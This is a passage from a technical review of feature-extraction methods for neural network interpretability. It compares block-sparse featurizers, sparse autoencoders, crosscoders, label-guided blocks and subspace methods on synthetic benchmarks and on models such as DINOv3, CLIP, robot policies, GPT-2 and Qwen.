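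In the steering test, two objects lay at opposite ends of a table, and the instruction named one of them. The researchers searched for a small set of features they could edit to make the robot reach for the other object. They then applied the same edits to 52 new combinations of scene and instruction. The results table shows the average number of features edited and the size of the effect, where 100 percent means that the edits worked as well as replacing the activations with ones from a run aimed at the other object.

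| Where the edit takes place | Blocks edited | Effect of blocks | Latents edited | Effect of latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name in the instruction | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Image patches | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Token that determines the movement | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

Blocks needed fewer edits than the SAE for the name and the image patches, but on the image patches the SAE's edits carried over much better to new scenes. Counting edits also favors blocks, because each block has three coordinates. Editing 20.4 blocks changes about 61 coordinates, compared with 36 for the SAE, though a person choosing what to edit may still prefer 20 units to 36. At the last token, where the model represents the target's position, a single SAE latent did almost as well as a block.

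In a further test, the robot carried out the whole task with the edited instruction token. It put the redirected object in the basket in 56 of 60 trials with block edits, compared with 45 of 60 with latent edits. Both kinds of edit changed a similar number of features, on average 2.3 blocks and 2.5 latents. This is the clearest practical advantage of blocks over matched SAE latents so far, though the test involved only three pairs of objects.

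The researchers also used a block to choose training data. In the model π₀.₅, one block becomes active when the robot recovers from a failed grasp. They retrained the model, ignoring its errors on the stretches of data where this block was strongly active, which removed 1.38 percent of the training signal. When someone closed the gripper by hand before a grasp, the retrained model took much longer to reopen it. The paper's table gives an average of 12.9 seconds, up from 3.1, while its text gives 14.3, up from 1.9. According to the table, the best other method of choosing data reached 5.7 seconds. The robot still completed all 20 ordinary trials. But none of the other methods used SAE latents, so the experiment doesn't show that the task required a block.

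### Features spread over several blocks

Most of the examples from vision models are single blocks that seem to contain a whole concept. Jerpelea and Ananthram tested how reliably training produces such blocks. They first trained the Grassmannian variant ten times on the same synthetic data, changing only the random starting values. The data contained 128 features, with four active at a time, and the BSF had 256 three-dimensional blocks.

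Straight lines, spheres, helices and tori almost always ended up in a single block. Other shapes needed one block in some runs and two in others, and occasionally even eight were not enough. But every feature fitted into a single block in at least one of the ten runs, so no shape was too difficult for the design. Most blocks in one run had a clear counterpart in another, and the exceptions were mainly blocks for features that tended to split. This agreement between runs is encouraging, given how unstable Paulo and Belrose found ordinary SAEs on a language model, though the synthetic data makes the task much easier.

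Doubling the number of blocks to 512 did not prevent the splitting, and raising k made it worse. With k = 8, twice the true number of active features, every feature was split over several blocks. The true number is unknown for a trained network, so setting k high to improve reconstruction may split features that the blocks should keep together. The Tournament Top-K rule, which stops overlapping blocks from being active together, raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 77 to 90 percent on data with correlated features. Jerpelea and Ananthram do not report testing it on a trained network.

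They did train ordinary BSFs on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, but they describe this work briefly and give few numbers. In rendered pictures that varied in colour, position, orientation, spatial frequency and shape, they found dedicated blocks for each property, which agrees with the lighting result of Fel and colleagues. Removing or inserting blocks on ImageNet pictures affected the corresponding features, but most features were split among several blocks, so they had to remove quite a few at once to see the effect. This qualifies the original account of DINOv3, because although some concepts may fit into a single block, one can't assume that a block contains all of the concept it responds to.

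The opposite problem, several features in one block, took a new form when Jerpelea and Ananthram built a block crosscoder, which uses one code for two models:

z = TopK(E_A x_A + E_B x_B)

The activations x_A and x_B are the two models' responses to the same picture, and each model has its own decoder. The aim is to find features that both models share. An ordinary latent gives both decoders the same single number, so two unrelated features can't easily share it. A block with b = 3 can hold a circle from model A in two dimensions and an unrelated line from model B in the third. The block then looks like a shared feature, although it represents a different feature in each model.

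The researchers reduced this problem by reserving some blocks for each model. Their crosscoder for DINOv3 and CLIP had 4,096 shared blocks and 2,048 reserved for each model, and it explained 71 percent of the variance for DINOv3 and 66 percent for CLIP. They then searched the crosscoder for the blocks from each model's separate BSF and found 82 percent of DINOv3's but only 53 percent of CLIP's. Of the blocks they found, 73 percent of DINOv3's were in its reserved set, while 62 percent of CLIP's were in the shared set.

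CLIP's visual features may be largely a subset of DINOv3's, or they may just be harder to recover. Jerpelea and Ananthram leave the question open. The result also fits poorly with their direct comparison of the two separate BSFs, in which few blocks lacked a counterpart in the other model. Reserving blocks in advance may have affected how many features became private.

### Guiding blocks with object labels

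Additional information during training might help keep a concept in one block when reconstruction alone doesn't. Chang and Krutsylo tried this with Guided Group Featurizers (GGF), which keep the Vanilla architecture but use outlines of labelled objects in training. Their main experiments used DINOv3 activations for 2,000 COCO training images and 75 kinds of object.

Training starts by giving each kind of object its own block. The block's initial directions are the strongest ones in the activations of patches that the object covers. The other blocks start from random directions. After a period of ordinary training, each kind of object gets the blocks that suit it best, and the loss becomes

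loss = reconstruction + λ_C × contrast + λ_D × detection

The contrast loss measures how well the chosen block reproduces what sets an object apart from the rest of the picture. For each object, let δx be the average activation on the object minus the average on patches without that kind of object, and let δr be the same difference in the block's contribution. The loss is ‖δx − δr‖²/‖δx‖², which is zero when the block alone reproduces the full difference. The detection loss is lower when a block's codes are long on the object and short elsewhere. A small controller adjusts λ_C and λ_D during training. The trained featurizer needs no labels to encode a new picture.

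Chang and Krutsylo measured how much of the object difference one block reproduces with a score they call Capture:

Capture = 1 − (sum of ‖δx − δr‖²)/(sum of ‖δx‖²)

They compute this score for each kind of object and then average the results. It differs from the subspace capture that Bhalla and colleagues defined. A block that contributed exactly half of every difference would score 75 percent. The table shows what each part of the method adds, using 4,096 blocks with b = 12 and k = 32. Patch ranking is 100 percent when ranking by code length puts every patch on the object above every patch without it.

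| Training | Capture | Patch ranking | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla, no labels | 21.4% | 51.7% | 0.804 |
| Starting directions from objects | 23.6% | 68.6% | 0.796 |
| Object losses added, fixed weights | 42.3% | 74.6% | 0.773 |
| Full GGF, adjusted weights | 42.8% | 74.8% | 0.769 |

The starting directions mainly help a block respond in the right place, while the object losses account for most of the increase in Capture. The controller adds very little. The improvement comes with some loss of reconstruction accuracy, so the blocks that best reconstruct DINOv3's activations differ from those that best match labelled objects.

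The low score for the Vanilla variant supports Jerpelea and Ananthram's finding that features spread over several blocks. In a comparison with 1,024 blocks, four Vanilla blocks together reached a Capture of 44.9 percent, slightly more than the 42.5 percent of a single GGF block. When Chang and Krutsylo widened trained Vanilla blocks from 8 to 12 directions, R² rose from 0.707 to 0.724, but Capture stayed at 22.5 percent.

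Removing one block's contribution from the activations lowered a fixed linear classifier's score for detecting the object by 47.2 percentage points for GGF and by only 6.3 for Vanilla. This test measures the effect on a classifier trained on DINOv3's activations, so it doesn't show how DINOv3 itself uses the blocks.

Results also depend on the variant. With 1,024 three-dimensional blocks and no labels, the Grassmannian variant had an average Capture of 16.5 percent, compared with 20.9 percent for Vanilla and 21.2 percent for Group Lasso, though it ranked patches slightly better than the others. Fel and colleagues took most of their DINOv3 examples from the Grassmannian variant. Chang and Krutsylo's figures suggest that its blocks find objects well but contain relatively little of what distinguishes them.

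Object categories may not match the concepts a model represents, however. DINOv3 may represent a dog through separate features for fur, snouts and legs, and a featurizer that kept these apart would have a low Capture for dogs even if it worked correctly. Chang and Krutsylo therefore also tested whether each block's strongest responses share any specific meaning, including a part or a material. They had a language model judge the responses in pairs, without telling it which method had produced them. With 75 blocks per method, it found a shared meaning in 93.4 percent of pairs for GGF and 59.9 percent for Vanilla. A Vanilla BSF trained with the same object losses, but without GGF's starting directions and controller, scored 67.9 percent. SLiCS, an earlier method that learns a separate set of directions for each labelled category, scored 83.4 percent. A language model from another company gave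 lower scores but also ranked GGF first.

The small number of blocks probably exaggerates the gap between GGF and Vanilla. Fel and colleagues used at least 4,096 blocks for DINOv3. With only 75, each Vanilla block has to represent many unrelated features, so the 59.9 percent figure is weak evidence of how coherent the blocks of a full-sized BSF are. Judging a block by its strongest responses may also overstate its coherence, because its weaker responses may be less consistent.

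Labels for some objects improved the blocks for others. When Chang and Krutsylo used labels for only half of the categories in training, the best GGF block for an excluded category detected 66.1 percent of the pictures that contained it, compared with 57.2 percent for Vanilla. Both had false alarms on about 5 percent of the other pictures. Excluded objects could still appear unlabeled in the training pictures, and the researchers needed labels for the excluded categories afterwards to find the right block and set its threshold.

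## The designs compared on shapes known in advance

Nobody knows the true features of a trained network, so researchers can only judge a featurizer indirectly. With synthetic data, they choose the features themselves and can compare each recovered unit with the original. Fel and colleagues built a synthetic benchmark and used it to compare their block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) with an ordinary SAE, SMixAE and a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA).

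### The benchmark

The data contain 128 features in a space of 128 dimensions. Half are line segments, and the other half are split roughly equally among circles, flat disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices. A segment spans one dimension, a circle or disk two, and each of the other shapes three. These dimensions add up to about 237, almost twice the 128 available, so the features must be in superposition.

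Fel and colleagues centred every shape on the origin and scaled it so that the average squared distance of its points from the origin was 1. Without this scaling, the Swiss rolls, whose coordinates run up to about 14, would have dominated training. They then gave each shape its own randomly oriented subspace. Each activation is the sum of one random point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, with no noise added. They generated 300,000 activations for training and 100,000 for testing.

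Scoring a feature takes three steps:

1. Find the block whose activity best predicts whether the feature is present.
2. Take the test activations that contain the feature and decode them with that block alone.
3. Compare the output m̂ with the feature's true contribution m.

The score is

R² = 1 − (sum of ‖m − m̂‖²)/(sum of ‖m − m̄‖²)

where m̄ is the feature's average contribution. An ordinary SAE has no blocks, so Fel and colleagues credited it with the latents that best fitted the feature, as many as the feature has span dimensions. A circle therefore gets two latents.

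The table shows the scores averaged over features. The ceiling comes from a method that is given the active features and their subspaces, and solves only for their contributions.

| Design | Mean R² | Mean R² after repair |
|---|---|---|
| BSFs, three variants | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Ceiling | 0.99 | |

Interference from other active features could account for most of the gap between the BSFs and the ceiling. Suppose an encoder projects the activation onto the correct subspace for a three-dimensional feature. The other three active features add an average squared length of 3 × 3/128, or 0.07, in that subspace, which limits R² to 0.93. For a segment the limit is 0.98, and the average over all 128 features is 0.96. The BSFs therefore score about as well as projecting onto the right subspaces would. The ceiling method does better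 because it solves for all four contributions together.

The score measures whether a few latents contain the whole feature, so the SAE can score low even when it reconstructs the activations well. Suppose eight latents tile a circle, with one active at a time. The SAE in this benchmark allows negative coefficients, so each latent covers two opposite arcs, and together the eight explain 98.7 percent of the circle's variance. But any two of them are active on only a quarter of the circle, so the score is 0.25.

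A single latent can represent a segment completely. If the SAE recovered the segments as well as the best BSF recovered its features, its average of 0.53 would imply a score of only about 0.1 for the curved shapes. Fel and colleagues don't report separate scores for segments and curved shapes, so the actual scores are unknown.

### What the repairs show

An MFA's responsibilities add up to 1. If they were divided evenly among the right components for the four active features, the MFA would return only a quarter of each feature's contribution, for an R² of 0.44. The MFA scored 0.38, and its R² for whole activations was about 0.47, both close to that figure.

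To repair the MFA, Fel and colleagues kept the subspaces its components had learned but changed how it combines them. For each activation, they selected the best-fitting subspaces and solved for their contributions jointly by least squares, so the contributions add up instead of being averaged. The rise from 0.38 to 0.88 suggests that the components had learned useful subspaces and that averaging was the main problem.

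However, comparing the repaired MFA with the BSFs is not fair. The repaired MFA solves a least-squares problem for every activation, while a BSF encodes each activation in a single pass. The repair can also include a short period of block TopK training, and if the 0.88 was measured after such training, some of the gain comes from the block-sparse objective.

With signed codes (no rectifier) and experts selected separately for each activation, SMixAE can represent the same functions as a Vanilla BSF if its hidden layer is wide enough. But this version scores 0.85, still at least 0.08 below the BSFs. The remaining gap must come from training, for instance from the starting weights or how the model controls the scale of its codes. A difference of this size between two designs is therefore weak evidence that one has the better architecture.

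### How far to trust the ranking

The data follow the additive model that BSFs assume, in which each feature lies in a flat subspace and each activation is the sum of a few features. If each activation came from a single region instead, the data would match the MFA's assumption, and the ranking might well reverse. The benchmark shows that BSFs can recover the kind of features they were designed for, but it provides no evidence that real features are of that kind.

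The settings could also match the data unusually well. The Vanilla variant did best with 256 blocks of four dimensions and four blocks active at a time. Four is the true number of active features, and each block has enough dimensions for any of the shapes. In a trained network, nobody knows the right number of active blocks, k, and Jerpelea and Ananthram found that setting it too high splits features. The benchmark also leaves out complications of real activations, such as noise, features that tend to occur together, and features that are much more common than others.

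Fel and colleagues designed the BSFs, the benchmark and the repairs, and trained the competing designs. They reported every design at its best settings, which reduces the risk that a competing design scored worse because of poor tuning. Jerpelea and Ananthram, who did not take part in the original study, found splitting but still agree that BSFs recover manifolds as single units where ordinary SAEs break them into pieces.

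Fel and colleagues chose the SAE's latents by how well they fit the true feature but chose blocks only by when they were active, which favors the SAE. However, the SAE gets only two directions for a circle, while a block in the best Vanilla BSF has four. The score also gives no credit for the other latents that tile a feature, even if someone could find them by their joint activity, as Bhalla and colleagues did.

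A comparison on real activations gave a similar result. In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 SAE latents and 8 blocks of their subspace-aware autoencoder (SASA) that responded to the names of months. The 12 dominant latents supplied 28 percent of the selected latents' total activity, while the two dominant blocks supplied 67 percent of the total length of the selected blocks' codes. SASA concentrated the feature much more than the SAE did, but still spread it over more than one block.

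### The designs side by side

The benchmark covers only some of the designs, so the table below compares all the main ones. "Sum" means several units can each contribute to an activation, and "choice" means they compete to explain it.

| Design | Unit | Selection | Sum or choice | Flat or curved | Training loss | Trained models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | One direction | Largest coefficients | Sum | Flat | Squared error | Many, including GPT-4 |
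| Gated SAE | One direction | A gate per latent | Sum | Flat | Squared error, L1 penalty on gates, auxiliary error | Gemma 7B and others |
| Switch SAE | One direction | Router, then TopK | Choice of expert, sum within it | Flat | Squared error, load balancing | GPT-2 small |
| SpaDE | One point | Distance | Weighted average | Flat pieces between points | Squared error, distance penalty | Small transformer, DINOv2 |
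| MFA | Region with b directions | Probability of each region | Choice | Flat | Negative log-probability of the data | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| MIXAE | Small autoencoder | Assignment network | Choice | Curved | Weighted error, entropy terms | None |
| SMixAE | Expert with b coordinates | Longest codes in a batch | Sum | Flat | Reconstruction error | Language models |
| BSF | Block of b directions | Longest codes, or a threshold on length | Sum | Flat | Squared error, auxiliary error; a length penalty in Group Lasso | InceptionV1, DINOv3, CLIP, SDXL, robot models |
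| SASA | Block of up to b dimensions | Longest codes | Sum | Flat | Squared error, nuclear norm | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B |
| VAEase | One latent | Its own noise level | Sum if the decoder is linear | Curved if the decoder is nonlinear | Squared error, penalty on informative latents | A Pythia model |
| Bilinear autoencoder | Quadratic function | Penalty, usually no hard selection | Sum, in the space of products | Curved | Squared error on products, activity penalty | Small Qwen, GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma and Llama models |

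No design in the table reconstructs the activation as a sum of separate contributions that each follow a curve. MIXAE chooses a single unit. The nonlinear version of VAEase, Lu and colleagues' design, decodes all its latents together. Bilinear autoencoders add up units, but only to reconstruct products, not the activation itself.

Fel and colleagues suggest another missing combination, a model made of factor analyzers that would keep an MFA's explicit probabilities but let several components be active at once instead of making them compete.

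### Dividing the space without a dictionary

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) describes a featurizer that divides the activation space into perpendicular subspaces that together fill it. Unlike a sparse dictionary, it doesn't select which units to use for each activation, because every activation has a component in every subspace.

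They start from the idea that many features exclude one another. For example, the previous token can be "the" or "under" but not both. Features that never occur together can share dimensions with little interference, so a network could store each group of such features in its own subspace, at right angles to the other groups.

Suppose three features lie in the xy plane and two others lie along the z axis, and each activation is the sum of exactly one feature from each group. In the xy plane, the activations then fall on three lines, so every point has close neighbours. In the xz plane, they spread out over an area, so neighbours are farther apart. Huang and Hahn's method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), therefore rotates the space to minimize the average distance to the nearest neighbour within each subspace.

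NDM begins with small subspaces of equal size. During training, it measures the mutual information between pairs of subspaces and merges a pair if this value, divided by the pair's combined dimension, is above a threshold. In a toy network with 40 features in 12 dimensions, NDM separated the two groups of 20 features almost perfectly, without any information about the features.

Huang and Hahn tested NDM on GPT-2 small using five pieces of information whose role in the model earlier researchers had traced, such as the previous token and the position of a sentence's subject. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from another prompt and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces. The coefficient is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if only one has any effect. NDM averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for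 subspaces built from clusters of SAE latents and 0.21 for random ones.

NDM's advantage over clustered latents depends on which effects the average includes. The reported averages combine raw effects with effects divided by each subspace's dimension or variance. On raw effects alone, NDM averages 0.69 and the clustered latents 0.68. Huang and Hahn also report NDM's results at the settings that did best on these tests.

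In Qwen2.5-1.5B, NDM separated information given in the prompt from information stored in the model. Each prompt contained a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by the start of the same sentence for the model to complete. The model repeated the false answer about 60 percent of the time. Replacing the contents of one 256-dimensional subspace with those from a prompt about an invented person raised this to 100 percent, apparently by removing the stored information about Planck. A different, 64-dimensional subspace affected only the use of the false statement.

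NDM's subspaces are much larger than blocks. The smallest have 32 dimensions, so a 768-dimensional layer of GPT-2 small has room for at most 24. One subspace encodes the identity of the current token, and a circle of weekdays could be a small part of such a subspace. NDM also can't give each feature its own subspace when the features together need more dimensions than the space has, as in Fel and colleagues' benchmark.

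Huang and Hahn compare each group of exclusive features to an irreducible feature as Engels and colleagues define it, but the two ideas conflict. If the axes of the example's xy plane are rotated so that the first lies along one of the three features, the second coordinate is zero whenever that feature is active. The group is therefore a mixture, which makes it reducible. NDM treats a variable with many exclusive values as one unit, while the test for irreducibility would split it.

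### Atoms with one direction each

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the single direction as the basic unit. They assume every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions, called atoms, with nonnegative coefficients. The atoms may overlap, but no combination of up to 2K of them may cancel or nearly cancel out.

They proved that these atoms are unique if every set of K atoms occurs together in sufficiently varied proportions. No other dictionary that meets the same conditions can describe all the activations exactly with fewer directions at a time. A dictionary with fewer directions in total would need at least 2K directions at a time for some activations. Something therefore counts as a unit in this theory if the most economical exact description requires it.

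Circles don't fit these assumptions. Suppose some activations consist only of a point on a circle around the origin. The points at 0 and 180 degrees add up to zero. If each were a sum of at most K atoms, adding the two sums would give a combination of at most 2K atoms that equals zero, which the theory forbids.

Weekdays instead form a cone, and three directions around the cone can reproduce it with positive coefficients. But all three would always be active together inside the cone, while the uniqueness theorem requires each atom to also occur without the others. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a curved feature consists of separate atoms.

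The theory also predicts that larger SAEs keep the common features that smaller ones find and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In one model, 73 percent of the decoder directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, and in the other, 69 percent did. SAEs trained on different sets of texts shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions.

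This is more stability than many researchers expected, but it doesn't rule out curved features. Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, so the directions could be up to 46 degrees apart. If a small SAE tiled a circle with 8 latents and a larger one with 32, every latent in the small SAE would have a match within 6 degrees.

Comparing when latents are active is a stricter test. If latents are treated as simply on or off, one that covers an eighth of a circle and one that covers a quarter of that arc have a correlation of only about 0.5. In Peng and colleagues' SAEs, 60 to 66 percent of the features passed a threshold of 0.7 on this measure, so most of them can't be part of an ever finer tiling. But latents that tile a curve the same way at every SAE size would pass both tests, and the latents for line position in Claude 3.5 Haiku roughly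 do this.

Peng and colleagues also found that some splitting is temporary. The best latent for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the SAE grew, then improved at the largest sizes. This drop in accuracy disappeared when the smaller SAEs had as many active latents as the largest. Dalili and Mahdavi found in their synthetic data that splitting became severe only when too few latents could be active. A tight limit on active latents may therefore cause some of the splitting that researchers attribute to one-dimensional units.

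One could test blocks for persistence in the same way, by checking whether their subspaces reappear in larger dictionaries and in those trained on other data. If a block persisted while the latents covering the same feature changed, that would be good evidence for treating the feature as one unit.
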